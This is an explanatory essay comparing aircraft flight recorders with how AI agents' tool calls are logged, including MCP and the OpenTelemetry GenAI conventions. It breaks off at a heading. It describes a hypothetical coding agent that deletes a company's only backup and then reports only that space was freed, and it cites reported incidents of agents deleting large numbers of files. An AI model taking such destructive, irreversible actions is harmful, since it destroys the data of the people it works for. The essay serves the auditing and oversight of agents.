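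Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed shortly after takeoff from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. Investigators recovered more than 49 hours of flight data and two hours of cockpit audio. According to FLYING's *Air India Crash Investigation Focuses on Fuel Switches*, the preliminary report from India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) states that the aircraft had reached 180 knots when the two engines' fuel switches changed from "RUN" to "CUTOFF", one second apart.

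Compared with the records in the 737 investigations, this one was very good. The recorder had stored the relevant parameters, and within a month investigators knew the order of events, but not why the switches had changed position. Aviation News Online's *Engine fuel switches cut off before Air India crash, preliminary report finds* describes the cockpit recording, in which one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel and the other replies that he did not. The preliminary report drew no conclusions and blamed nobody, according to Fortune's *Fuel to Air India jet engines was cut off moments before crash* (2025).

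When a switch parameter changes from one of its two values to the other, a pilot might have moved the switches deliberately or by mistake, or a fault might have produced the same readings. Investigators have to look outside the recording to tell which happened. In July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the switches' locking mechanism but were still examining the thrust control module, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026).

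The meaning of the switch data is in dispute. A month earlier, a pilots' federation had used simulator tests to argue that the switches stayed in "RUN" during the first seconds of the flight, as Chitra reported in *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash*. The federation's findings point towards an electrical or systems failure. Its interest in clearing the pilots is a reason for caution, but investigators still have to rule out such a failure, because faulty sensors or wiring can make a recorded value wrong.

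On 18 November 2026 the government told India's Supreme Court that the final report was nearly complete and asked for another two to three weeks, according to Mehta in *Air India AI 171 Crash*. The final report may settle how the switches changed position. A cockpit camera would probably have shown whether a hand touched them, and whose it was. If a pilot moved them, investigators would still need other evidence to explain why, even with camera footage.

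### Why revision after accidents worked

The US list was never complete, and each version reflected the accidents investigators already knew about. It still became far more useful over time, largely for reasons to do with the aviation industry.

Airlines fly large numbers of very similar aircraft. In 1995 the 737 made up about 23% of the US airline fleet, and Boeing had records of 187 flight control incidents on the type since 1970. A parameter added because of one crash could therefore help explain an incident on any of a thousand other aircraft. The FAA could also estimate the cost of the change, because it knew how many aircraft of each version were flying and what equipment they carried.

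Aircraft also change slowly. The 737 entered the fleet in the late 1960s and was still in production when the FAA issued its final rule in 2008. Rudder position meant the same thing throughout, so a parameter could spend years in hearings, proposals and deadlines and still apply to the aircraft in service. Even at this pace, the 737's rudder was redesigned before the rule about recording it was finished. An operator can give an AI agent a new tool between one run and the next, so a field added after an incident has much less time to be useful.

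Aviation also has investigators whose job includes asking for better records. The NTSB can make a specific public recommendation, with a deadline and a cost estimate, to an agency that can order airlines to install equipment. It cannot issue such orders itself. After a serious accident, the US rule requires the airline to remove the recorder and keep its data for at least 60 days, or longer if the NTSB asks. Investigators are also supposed to look for causes without assigning blame. The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026) reports that the AAIB made this point to India's Supreme Court and cited a legal ban on disclosing the cockpit voice recording to outside committees or the public.

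The NTSB's recommendations were often slow to take effect, as the FAA's long resistance over cost shows. But in its 1995 letter, the NTSB also urged manufacturers and airlines to act before the law required it. Boeing equipped new 737s to record the three rudder parameters from July 2000, more than eight years before the FAA made them compulsory.

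## Can an agent's actions be listed in advance?

The FAA could require airlines to record the position of a 737's rudder because every 737 has one, and Boeing's engineers knew how far it could move. The case against a similar list for AI agents is a short argument:

1. A fixed parameter list needs quantities that its authors can name beforehand, each with one settled meaning.
2. A general-purpose tool, such as a shell, lets an agent compose actions that nobody named beforehand.
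3. Therefore, no fixed list describes the actions of an agent that has such a tool.

The first premise follows from the purpose of a list, which is to let engineers test recordings and investigators compare them. It does not hold for all recording, since a cockpit voice recorder needs no list. The second premise is true of only some agents. The conclusion is too strong, because a fixed list can describe part of what any agent does.

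### An agent that deletes a backup

An invented example makes the argument easier to test. A small company's server is running out of disk space, and an employee asks a coding agent to free 200 GB. The agent has one tool, `shell`. It lists the largest folders and finds that `/data` is full of big, old files. It then writes a one-line script, saves it as `cleanup.sh` and runs it with the command `bash cleanup.sh`. The script reads:

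`find /data -type f -size +1G -mtime +90 -delete`

This line deletes every file in `/data` that is larger than about 1 GB and has not changed for more than 90 days. It removes 31 files, including a backup of the company's customer database, and frees 240 GB. The company used to keep a second copy of the backup with a storage provider, but that account lapsed a month earlier, so the agent has deleted the only copy. The script finishes without an error, and the agent reports that it has freed the space.

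A real agent made a similar mistake in August 2026, when it confused a developer's home directory with a temporary backup and deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

### Why the number of possible commands is not the obstacle

A shell accepts too many commands to list individually. A standard English keyboard can type 95 characters, including the space, so a 200-character command has 95^200 possibilities, or about 10^395, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

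Flight data has a similar number of possibilities. If each of the 91 parameters on the US list filled one 12-bit word, a single sample of them all would be 1,092 bits long and have up to 2^1,092 possible values, or about 10^329. This is an upper limit, because some parameters need only one bit and no aircraft could be in most of the resulting states. But two consecutive samples have up to about 10^657 combinations, far more than the command. Each second of an Airbus A380's recording contains 1,024 words, which have up to about 10^3,699 combinations.

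Regulators do not need to list every combination of flight recorder values, because they define each of the 91 parameters separately. Each definition holds whatever the other 90 values are. An altitude of 10,000 ft, for example, means the same thing at any airspeed. Adding a parameter multiplies the number of combinations by up to 4,096 but requires only one more definition. The characters in a shell command cannot be defined separately in this way, because a single character has no meaning of its own.

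### How a command gets its meaning

Small changes to a flight reading usually make small differences. Changing the last bit of an altitude reading moves it by 5 ft. In the cleanup script, however, changing `+90` to `-90` makes the script delete recent files and keep old ones. Without `-delete`, the script only prints a list. Moving `-delete` to straight after `/data` keeps all the same words but makes the script delete each file before checking its size or age, because `find` works through its conditions from left to right.

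A command's effect also depends on the state of the machine. The command `bash cleanup.sh` runs whatever `cleanup.sh` contains at that moment. The script doesn't name any of the 31 files, and it would delete nothing on a server whose `/data` folder held only small files. The backup it deleted was the last copy because an account with another company had lapsed, which no inspection of the server would have revealed.

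The state of the machine has mattered in real incidents too. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that in September 2026 an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a folder that leads to another location on the disk, so a program that empties it can delete files outside the folder named in the command.

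In another case, an agent deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, had wanted the agent to clean up after other agents, according to PCWPlus' *Egy AI-ügynök törölt 700 GB-nyi fontos adatot*. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision". A variable is a name that stands for a value set elsewhere, such as the path of a folder, so a command that deletes "the folder in this variable" looks the same whether the path leads to a folder of temporary files or to the entire home directory.

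A flight recording also needs its layout document, but one document covers every flight until somebody reprograms the aircraft's equipment. The equivalent for a shell command would be a copy of everything on the machine that could affect the command, and the agent's next command might make that copy outdated.

### Tools and programs that appear during a run

An agent's tools can change after engineers have designed its log. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. MCP's maintainers reported in July 2026 that developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

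Under MCP, a program called a server offers the tools. The agent's software sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model can then call any tool on the list.

The set of tools may change over time, and the server can notify any client that has asked to be told of changes. In a discussion titled *MCP* on the user forum of Cursor, a coding tool, one contributor described three ways this happens. A server may start with a single tool for finding the others, offer more tools after the user logs in, or inspect a software project and then offer tools suited to it. The current Model Context Protocol documentation restricts these practices by forbidding changes to the list as a side effect of another request on the same connection. The list may still change over time and may depend on the user's permissions.

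Since each new tool comes with its own schema, a logger could store the schema with every call. An investigator would then know each argument's type, even for a tool created after the logger was designed. But the same tool name could still refer to different tools in different runs. According to the documentation, two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and the servers' own names may not be unique either.

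The units can differ as well. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) contains two sample weather tools. One returns a line of text with the temperature in Fahrenheit, and the other returns a number in Celsius. A tool may also come with labels that describe its behaviour, but MCP requires clients to treat these as untrustworthy unless they come from a trusted server. By contrast, a regulator must approve an airliner's altimeter before the aircraft carries passengers.

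Agents can also create new actions without being given a new tool. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, describes a move from predefined function calls towards running code and operating ordinary software through the screen. An agent that acts by writing code can use loops and conditions, so a single call can have any number of effects. The cleanup script made 31 deletions in one call, and the agent did not have to know the number beforehand. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, builds its own collection of tools by saving code that has worked, which it later retrieves and combines.

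### Why readings at intervals would miss these actions

A flight recorder can sample altitude at set intervals because altitude can change only so much between readings. Recording the state of an agent's machine every second would be less reliable, because a file is either present or absent and there is no limit on how many can change between readings. The agent in the September 2026 incident deleted an average of more than 400 files per second.

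Some actions would leave no difference between the readings. A script could copy a file of passwords, send the copy to another machine and delete the local copy, all within half a second. More frequent readings would shorten the time between them, but reading everything on a large disk even once takes much longer than a second.

Engineers could instead sample a few states, as an FDR does when it stores whether the autopilot is on, but someone would have to choose those states in advance. A recorder could check every second that the customer backup still existed, but only if someone had already listed it, and a company that had thought to do that would probably have kept a second copy.

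Recording events instead of taking readings solves the timing problem, but it does not settle how an entry should describe the act.

### One act, many descriptions

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in human action. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, observed that a single action can have many descriptions, and that a person may know of it under some descriptions but not others. Holton, in *Anscombe II*, quotes her example of a man sawing a plank, who is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and producing a great deal of sawdust. All of these descriptions are true, but the man may not know that the plank is Smith's.

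Donald Davidson's essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) has a similar example. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. He also unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one act with four descriptions. He adds that a reason explains an act only under some of its descriptions. The man's wish for light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler.

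Anscombe's best-known case is a man pumping water into the tank that supplies a house. Someone else has contaminated the source with a slow poison (God and the Good Life, *Anscombe’s Intention*). In moving his arm up and down, the man is working the pump, refilling the tank and poisoning the people in the house. The same movements would have been harmless if the water had been clean. Speaks (2004) notes in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* that such outside circumstances may explain why a further description applies to an action.

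The agent's act also has many true descriptions, and most of them depend on facts outside the tool call:

| Description of what the agent did | What makes it true |
|---|---|
| Ran `bash cleanup.sh` | The text of the tool call |
| Deleted 31 files | The script and the contents of the disk at that moment |
| Freed 240 GB | The sizes of those files |
| Did what the employee asked | The wording of the request |
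| Destroyed the only copy of a backup | The lapse of the storage account a month earlier |

This table has no natural end. If the company had promised its customers to keep their records for seven years, the agent also broke that promise. Some descriptions become true only later. If the main database fails three weeks after the cleanup, the agent's script will have caused the company to lose its customer data, but no logger could have recorded this when the script ran. Anscombe raises the same difficulty when she asks at what point the man at the pump poisons the household.

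Asking for reasons may not reveal the description that matters. *Intention*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that repeating the question "Why?" puts many of an action's descriptions in order. The man moves his arm to pump water, and he pumps water to refill the tank. The agent's chain would go from running the script to deleting old files to freeing space for the employee, and would not include destroying the last backup.

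A pilot's actions can also be described in many ways, so having many descriptions does not by itself rule out a fixed list. Moving a fuel switch to "CUTOFF" also stops an engine, and shortly after takeoff it may cause a crash. Regulators could choose the plainest description, the position of the switch, because the aircraft's design connects the switch to the engine the same way on every flight. The investigators of Air India flight 171 already knew what a fuel switch does, but an investigator of the deleted backup would have to work out what the script did on that server that day, and then whether another copy existed.

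### Could an operator log every byte?

One objection to the argument is that an agent acts only through a finite interface, the software around the model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this software the harness, meaning all the code that runs between calls to the model. A harness could store every byte of every request and result, whatever the agent did.

The objection is correct about storage, and a full transcript would be valuable. In the backup example, it would include the text of the script. But a transcript does not provide comparable parameters. An analyst with data from a thousand 737 flights can search one column of numbers to find every flight on which the rudder moved more than ten degrees. A thousand agent transcripts have no column for "destroyed the last copy of something", or even a reliable one for deletions, because an agent can delete a file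 with `rm`, with `find`, with a program in any language or by overwriting it. A search for the word "delete" would miss `rm` and also return runs in which the agent only discussed deleting something.

The obvious alternative, reading the transcripts, has proved difficult to do well. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites Who&When, a set of logs from failed runs by groups of agents. The best of three initial methods found the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Models that can read long texts were also poor at finding errors in TRAIL, a set of human-annotated agent records. Newer models may do much better than these early results.

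A capable model could read each transcript and fill in a table, with a column for whether the agent destroyed anything irreplaceable. The table would help people search large numbers of runs, but its entries would be judgements, and another model, or a later version of the same one, might judge differently. Technicians can check a flight recorder's aileron reading by measuring the aileron, but somebody would have to investigate the incident to check whether an agent destroyed something irreplaceable.

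A stronger version of the objection is that actions can be listed in advance at the level of the operating system. Ordinary programs do nearly all their work on files and networks through a few hundred system calls, which are fixed requests to the operating system to do things like open a file, delete one or connect to another machine. These calls have typed arguments and settled meanings, so engineers can write a fixed list of them that covers even a program the agent has just written. In the example, a log based on that list would record 31 deletions and the name of each file.

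A fixed list can describe an agent's actions as operations on files and connections, but those descriptions are rarely what an investigator most needs. For example, deleting a company's last backup and deleting a temporary file would both be listed as file deletions.

### Could every tool have typed arguments?

Another objection is that designers can avoid the problem by giving agents only narrow tools. Each argument would then have a type, such as a number, a date or a choice from a short list. For example, the schema for MCP's Celsius weather tool requires the temperature to be a number and gives its unit. A schema can also set a minimum and a maximum, and would then resemble an entry in a flight recorder's list, although it would normally have no accuracy limit.

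*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) takes this approach much further. A human expert first writes an ontology, a formal account of the things in a field and how they relate to one another. A language model derives roles from the ontology, agents and people fill those roles, and the system records every decision in a ledger that allows only new entries. Sterling proves that the system's runs are correct in fields that suit the method, and gives healthcare billing compliance and the disclosure of security flaws as examples. In both, an expert could set out the relevant concepts before any agent started work. The approach works because it meets the conditions in the argument's first premise.

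An action's type is much less informative when a tool accepts code. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes an agent whose every response must match one of two patterns, one for code and the other for a final answer. The plan, code and answer each have a maximum length, and a parser turns the response into a typed action. But the code field contains shell commands, so the type shows only that the agent ran code, not what the code did.

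Even a number with a fixed range may not have a fixed meaning. Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse. The coordinates of a click have a range and a resolution, like a flight parameter, but a click at 640 across and 412 down might save a document or send a payment, depending on what is on the screen.

Free text can still have a settled meaning. The FCA's *Content and format of order records*, which sets out the records that algorithmic trading firms must keep, includes a field of up to 140 characters for a client's surname. Nobody could list every surname in advance, but whatever the field contains is a surname. A shell command is also text, but it is an instruction whose effect depends on what it says and where it runs. A fixed list can accommodate text that only identifies something much more easily than text that is an instruction or a promise.

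### A trading algorithm

Some automated systems act only in ways that a regulator can list. A trading algorithm may follow a strategy that nobody outside the firm understands, but it can affect the market only by placing, changing and cancelling orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) lists 51 fields for these orders and the auctions and trading sessions around them. The operators of trading venues, such as stock exchanges, have to keep the records. Some of the fields are:

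| Field | What it contains | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Execution within firm | The person or algorithm responsible for carrying out the trade | A national identity number, or up to 50 characters for an algorithm |
| Date and time | When the event took place | A standard format in universal time, with fractions of a second |
| Sequence number | The event's place in the order of events | A whole number |
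| Event | What happened to the order | One of 13 codes, or a code of the venue's own |
| Limit price | The highest price for a buyer or the lowest for a seller | A decimal number, in a currency, a percentage or basis points |
| Buy-sell indicator | The direction of the order | `BUYI` or `SELL` |

The 13 event codes distinguish, for example, an order that the trader cancelled from one that the venue cancelled. The venue records each event when it happens, and the sequence number shows which came first when two events have the same timestamp. A fixed list therefore does not require readings at intervals.

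The regulation also deals with actions that no one could foresee when it was written. Venues keep inventing new types of order, so each venue records an order's type using its own name for that type, in a field of up to 50 characters. It must also classify every order as a limit order, which can trade at once, or a stop order, which becomes active only when the price meets a set condition. With this classification, a regulator can place an order of an unfamiliar type correctly in the order book, the venue's list of open orders.

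The classification works because the venue designs its order types and runs the system that matches buyers with sellers, so it knows how each type will behave before accepting orders of that type. No one is in the same position with shell commands. The shell's developer does not know what an agent will write, and computer scientists have proved that no general method can work out from a program's text everything it will do.

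Even this list leaves out some descriptions of what traders do. A trader might place large orders to mislead others and cancel them before anyone can accept. Each order would have ordinary values in every field, and none of the 51 fields records market manipulation. The regulation's stated aim is to help authorities spot suspicious patterns across many orders, so people still have to judge what the patterns mean, but they can start with records that mean the same thing at every venue.

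### A service agent and a coding agent

A customer service agent for an online shop might have five tools, which let it look up an order, track a parcel, change a delivery address, refund up to £100 and pass the conversation to a person. The shop can write a fixed list of parameters to log for all five. It could then use the logs to add up a month's refunds or find every customer whose address changed just before a delivery.

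The agent also writes replies, and these could contain almost anything. It might promise a refund a year after purchase when the shop allows 30 days, or assure a customer that a product is safe for a child with an allergy. The shop can store each reply whole, with its time and the customer's number, but a list of typed fields would not capture what the agent had promised. A list made in advance can therefore cover the agent's refunds and address changes, but its replies have to be read to find out what it told customers.

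For a coding agent with a shell, the fixed list covers only the envelope of each call and whatever operations the operating system reports. Its designers could extend the list by replacing the shell with narrower tools, such as one that only deletes a named file. Each deletion would then have its own entry, but the agent could no longer do anything for which it had no tool. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the same trade-off between predefined calls, which are safer because their scope is restricted, and code, which offers much richer control.

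A general-purpose tool also makes the records of an agent's narrower tools less informative. Suppose the shop gave its service agent a shell to fix problems on the website. If the shell could reach the payment provider, the agent could send a refund request without using the refund tool. An empty refund field would then no longer show that the agent had made no refund, even though the field would still have the same type and £100 limit and every entry in it would still be accurate.

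## How the OpenTelemetry conventions record an agent's actions

An online shop can log its service agent's refunds in fields designed for refunds, but a format meant for every company's agents has to work with tools its designers don't know about and with general-purpose tools such as shells. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI therefore name the kinds of operation an agent's software performs, such as calling a model or running a tool. They define a few fixed fields for each operation and leave its content open.

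### What OpenTelemetry provides

OpenTelemetry supplies libraries that create spans, a protocol for sending them to another system, and semantic conventions for naming their attributes. It does not store or display logs itself. Vendors such as Honeycomb and Datadog sell systems that receive spans and let engineers search them. Engineers call the code that creates spans "instrumentation", which can be part of the agent's own software or a separate library that attaches to it.

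Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the AI software vendor TrueFoundry, points out that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means. The OpenTelemetry protocol is like the frame that carries words to a flight recorder, and the conventions are like the layout document that explains them. A span carries each attribute's name next to its value, so an investigator can find a number without a layout document but still needs the conventions to know what the number includes.

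OpenTelemetry formed a working group on generative AI in April 2024, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), an article by the database vendor Greptime. The group started with calls to language models and later added agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

### Fifty attributes and nine operations

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* attribute registry listed 50 current attributes in late November 2026, all with names beginning with `gen_ai`. Each entry has a type, a description and usually some sample values. None has an accuracy limit or a sampling interval, as entries in a flight recorder's parameter list do.

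The list still reflects the group's original task. Twelve attributes describe the request to a model, four describe the response, five count tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and only seven describe tools.

The attribute `gen_ai.operation.name` identifies the kind of operation that a span records. It has nine well-known values:

- `chat`, `text_completion` and `generate_content` are requests for a model to produce something.
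- `embeddings` converts text into lists of numbers, which software can use for searching.
- `retrieval` fetches documents from a search system or database.
- `create_agent` and `invoke_agent` set up an agent and give it work.
- `invoke_workflow` starts a workflow, such as a pipeline of several agents.
- `execute_tool` runs a tool.

Instrumentation must use one of these names if it applies and may otherwise use its own. The EU's rules for trading venues similarly list 13 event codes and let venues add their own.

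Adding an operation to the list can be simple. In April 2026, the contributor Krishnachaitanyakc proposed the name `plan` in *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation*, arguing that planning has its own duration and can fail separately from the steps around it. The proposal needed no new attributes. Wang reports that the conventions included planning and memory operations by August. These additions describe more of what an agent's software does, but neither they nor the nine names in the registry describe effects on the world, such as deleting a file or making a payment.

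### Four levels of obligation

For each kind of span, the conventions list the attributes that instrumentation should record and give each one a requirement level, which states how strongly instrumentation is obliged to record it. The table shows the number of attributes at each level for model-call and tool-call spans, based on the April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

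| Requirement level | Obligation | Model call | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Always record the attribute | 2 | 1 |
| Conditionally required | Record it when a stated condition holds | 7 | 1 |
| Recommended | Normally record it, if it is available | 15 | 4 |
| Opt-in | Record it only if the user asks for it | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 28 | 8 |

The second level resembles the US flight recorder rule's requirement to record some parameters only "when an information source is installed". A model call's conversation identifier, for example, is required only when the instrumentation has one available. Airlines are legally required to follow the US rule, but software developers can choose whether to follow OpenTelemetry's conventions.

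The conventions define more than three times as many attributes for a model call as for a tool call, probably because model calls are much more alike than tool calls are. Nearly every provider accepts a model name and a limit on the length of the output, and many accept a "temperature", which controls how random the output is. Tools such as a weather lookup, a bank transfer and a command that erases a disk share little beyond a name, some input and perhaps a result.

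### The fields of a tool call

Every tool falls under the single operation `execute_tool`. These are the eight attributes of its span:

| Attribute | Type | Level | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | String | Required | `execute_tool` |
| `error.type` | String | Conditionally required, if the call ended in an error | A category of error, such as `timeout` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | String | Recommended | The tool's name |
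| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | String | Recommended, if available | An identifier for this call |
| `gen_ai.tool.description` | String | Recommended, if available | A description, such as "Multiply two numbers" |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | String | Recommended, if available | `function`, `extension` or `datastore` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Any | Opt-in | The tool's input |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Any | Opt-in | The tool's output, if the call succeeded |

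Like every OpenTelemetry span, the span also has a start time, an end time and a parent identifier. These and the first six attributes make up the envelope, and the last two attributes are the payload.

In a span that records a tool call, the operation's name is the only attribute that must always be present. The tool's name is only recommended, although the span's name should include it. A span could therefore meet every strict requirement and show only that some tool ran at a certain time.

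The tool's type mainly indicates where the tool runs. For a `function`, the model supplies the arguments and software on the client's side runs the tool. An `extension` calls an outside service from the agent's side, and a `datastore` looks up information. A shell on the user's computer and a calculator would both normally be a `function`, so an investigator could not use the type to separate harmless tools from dangerous ones.

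A tool call's arguments and result have the type "any", which allows text, numbers, lists or combinations of these. OpenTelemetry expects each to be an object, a set of named values, so that software can pick out one argument without reading the rest. But each tool's developer chooses the names. One shell tool might call its input `command` and another `script`, so a search for `command` would miss the second tool's input.

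The developer also chooses the units, as with MCP's sample weather tools. OpenTelemetry's sample result is a forecast with a high of 75 and a low of 60, with no field for the temperature scale.

The conventions have an opt-in attribute of the model call that could help with this. `gen_ai.tool.definitions` holds the definitions of the tools available to the model, including their argument schemas. Because the definitions can be long, OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentation leave out their optional parts by default.

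### The deleted backup as a span

The agent that deleted a company's only backup would have produced at least three tool spans: one for listing the large folders, one for saving the script and one for running it. The table shows the span for running the script, with invented times and identifiers.

| Field | Default settings | Content switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Span name | `execute_tool shell` | `execute_tool shell` |
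| Start time | 10:15:40.2 | 10:15:40.2 |
| End time | 10:15:43.4 | 10:15:43.4 |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `shell` | `shell` |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | `function` | `function` |
| `gen_ai.tool.description` | Run a command | Run a command |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_003` | `call_003` |
| `error.type` | Absent | Absent |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Absent | `{"command": "bash cleanup.sh"}` |
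| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Absent | `{"exit_code": 0, "output": ""}` |

A span recorded with default settings would show an investigator that a shell tool ran for 3.2 seconds and reported no error. The spans for listing the folders and saving the script would look the same apart from their times and identifiers.

Turning on content recording adds the command, but still nothing in this span shows a deletion. The command includes the script's name but not its contents, and the result is empty because `find` prints nothing when it deletes files. The `-delete` line is in the arguments of the earlier span, in which the agent saved `cleanup.sh`, so the investigator has to connect the two spans to work out what happened. If the script had already been on the server and the agent had run it without reading it, no span would contain its text.

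Both versions of the span follow the conventions. The first is what an operator would get without changing any settings.

### Why content is off by default

OpenTelemetry treats instructions, user messages and model outputs as sensitive and often large. It advises against capturing them by default because of storage costs, regulation, and the need to control access to user data separately from operational data. An engineer looking for a slow model call, for example, rarely needs to read what customers wrote.

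OpenTelemetry has become more cautious about capturing prompts and outputs. An early version of its conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed instrumentation to capture them as long as users could turn capture off, but now capture is off unless users turn it on.

Tool calls raise the same concerns. Anthropic warns administrators of Cowork, its agent for office work, that exported tool parameters may include file paths, command arguments and other sensitive values. Even with content turned off, Cowork's exported records include users' email addresses, the paths of connected folders and API error messages.

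Logs can take up a lot of space because `gen_ai.input.messages` stores the whole history of the run again at every model call. Suppose each step adds 5 kilobytes of text. The hundredth call would then have an input of 500 kilobytes, and recording the input of all 100 calls would take about 25 megabytes, roughly 50 times as much as the new text. Six such runs would take up more space than 25 hours of flight data recorded at 1,024 words a second.

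Regulators made recording cockpit conversation compulsory and restricted access to the recordings. OpenTelemetry cannot control who reads a company's logs, so its cautious default of leaving content out is reasonable. However, investigators will have that content only if the operator turned on content recording before the incident, when nobody knew which run would matter.

### Three ways to handle content

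OpenTelemetry offers application developers three patterns:

1. Record no content. This is the default.
2. Record it in attributes on the span. This suits situations in which the volume is manageable and privacy rules either do not apply or are already met, such as testing before release.
3. Store it in a separate system and put a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, because the content can then have its own access controls.

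The second pattern is the simplest because it keeps everything in one place. But anyone with access to the traces can read the content. The content may also exceed the receiving system's size limits, so instrumentation may shorten individual messages.

In the third pattern, developers can supply a small program called a hook, which receives the content and uploads it. The hook can edit the content first, for example to remove customers' names. Many systems keep only a sample of their traces to save money, but OpenTelemetry recommends running the hook even when the sampler discards the span, so a company could have the full content of a run without a matching trace.

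The hook receives a model's input and output messages, but not the attributes of tool spans. It would normally still receive the command `bash cleanup.sh`, because the model's output contains the tool call. The command's result would arrive in the input to the next model call. An investigator would need the tool call's identifier to match this content to the right tool span.

The *Agent Flight Recorder* follows a similar pattern but adds a hash of the content, which OpenTelemetry's specification does not require. The specification also does not define how to write the reference to the stored content and has only a "TODO" note there, so a tool built to follow one company's references may not recognise another's.

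The setting that turns content on also varies between products:

| Software | Setting |
|---|---|
| Many instrumentation libraries, according to Greptime | `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT` |
| OpenLLMetry's library for Anthropic models, according to Coralogix, a monitoring vendor | `TRACELOOP_TRACE_CONTENT` |
| Claude Code, for the details of tool calls, according to Anthropic | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` |

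An operator who uses the wrong setting might not find out until someone needs the content. Claude Code also has separate switches for different kinds of content. `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` adds the full shell command to the record of a tool call, while user prompts and tool output each have their own switch.

### Tools on other machines

An MCP server may belong to a different company from the agent that calls it. Greptime describes how this led the agent's software and the server to produce separate traces, with nothing to show that they belonged to the same run.

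The MCP conventions, added in version 1.39, connect the two traces. The agent's software sends the identifiers of its trace and current span along with the tool call. The server then records its own span as a child of the agent's span. An engineer can see from the resulting tree how much of a slow call's time was spent on the server and how much between the agent and the server. This works only if both programs create spans and pass on the identifiers.

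Greptime's sample span is for a weather tool and still has the operation name `execute_tool`. It also includes the MCP method (`tools/call`), session identifier, protocol version and transport. These fields describe the connection. They might help an investigator distinguish two servers that both offer a tool called `search`, but they do not record what either tool does.

Under the conventions, if other instrumentation is already recording the tool call, the MCP instrumentation should add its fields to the existing span instead of creating another, so that the call isn't counted twice.

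Anthropic's Claude Code uses a similar method for shell commands. When tracing is on, it passes the current span's identifiers to any program that the shell starts, and a program that supports tracing can then add its own spans. Standard commands such as `find` do not support tracing, so the method would have added nothing to the trace of the deleted backup.

### A vocabulary that keeps changing

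Every version of OpenTelemetry's conventions from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the generative AI conventions. The table is based on Greptime's list for those five versions and Wang's account of 1.42.

| Version | Main changes for generative AI |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | A new format for chat history; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` |
| 1.38 | Tool definitions, details of tool calls and evaluation results |
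| 1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
| 1.40 | Spans for retrieving documents; counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | The `invoke_workflow` operation; counts of tokens used for reasoning |
| 1.42 | Removal of the generative AI conventions to a separate repository |

On 5 May 2026 OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for its generative AI conventions so that they could develop at their own pace. Less than three weeks later, the repository had 123 open issues. The old documentation now contains only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, and the project no longer maintains the conventions there.

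On 4 December, the software developer Holloran (2026) reported in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", which means that names can change. In June, the repository's front page showed that OpenTelemetry had published no releases, and it had a "TODO" in place of the address that identifies the schema. Wang found no official release by 21 August. Some websites nevertheless describe the conventions as stable since June 2026, perhaps because they mistook the move for a release. The article by Business Tech Navigator also lists an attribute called `gen_ai.tool.status`, which does not appear in OpenTelemetry's registry.

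OpenTelemetry asks instrumentation that uses version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep producing the old names unless the user opts in to the new ones, so that a company's existing searches and charts don't break. As a result, two libraries can both follow this advice and use different names for the same fact. Coralogix notes that OpenLLMetry's library for Anthropic models still produces `gen_ai.system`, the name that version 1.37 replaced.

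Newer names can also differ. Tokens that a provider stores for reuse are named `cache_creation` in the registry and `cache_write` in Holloran's code, so a search for one name would miss records that use the other. Holloran advises developers to pin the version of their instrumentation and avoid building charts that would be hard to change.

The frequent changes are partly progress, because they extended the conventions to cover MCP and workflows. But investigators need to compare records made at different times, and someone searching a year of an agent's traces may have to look for one quantity under several names.

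### When one name has two meanings

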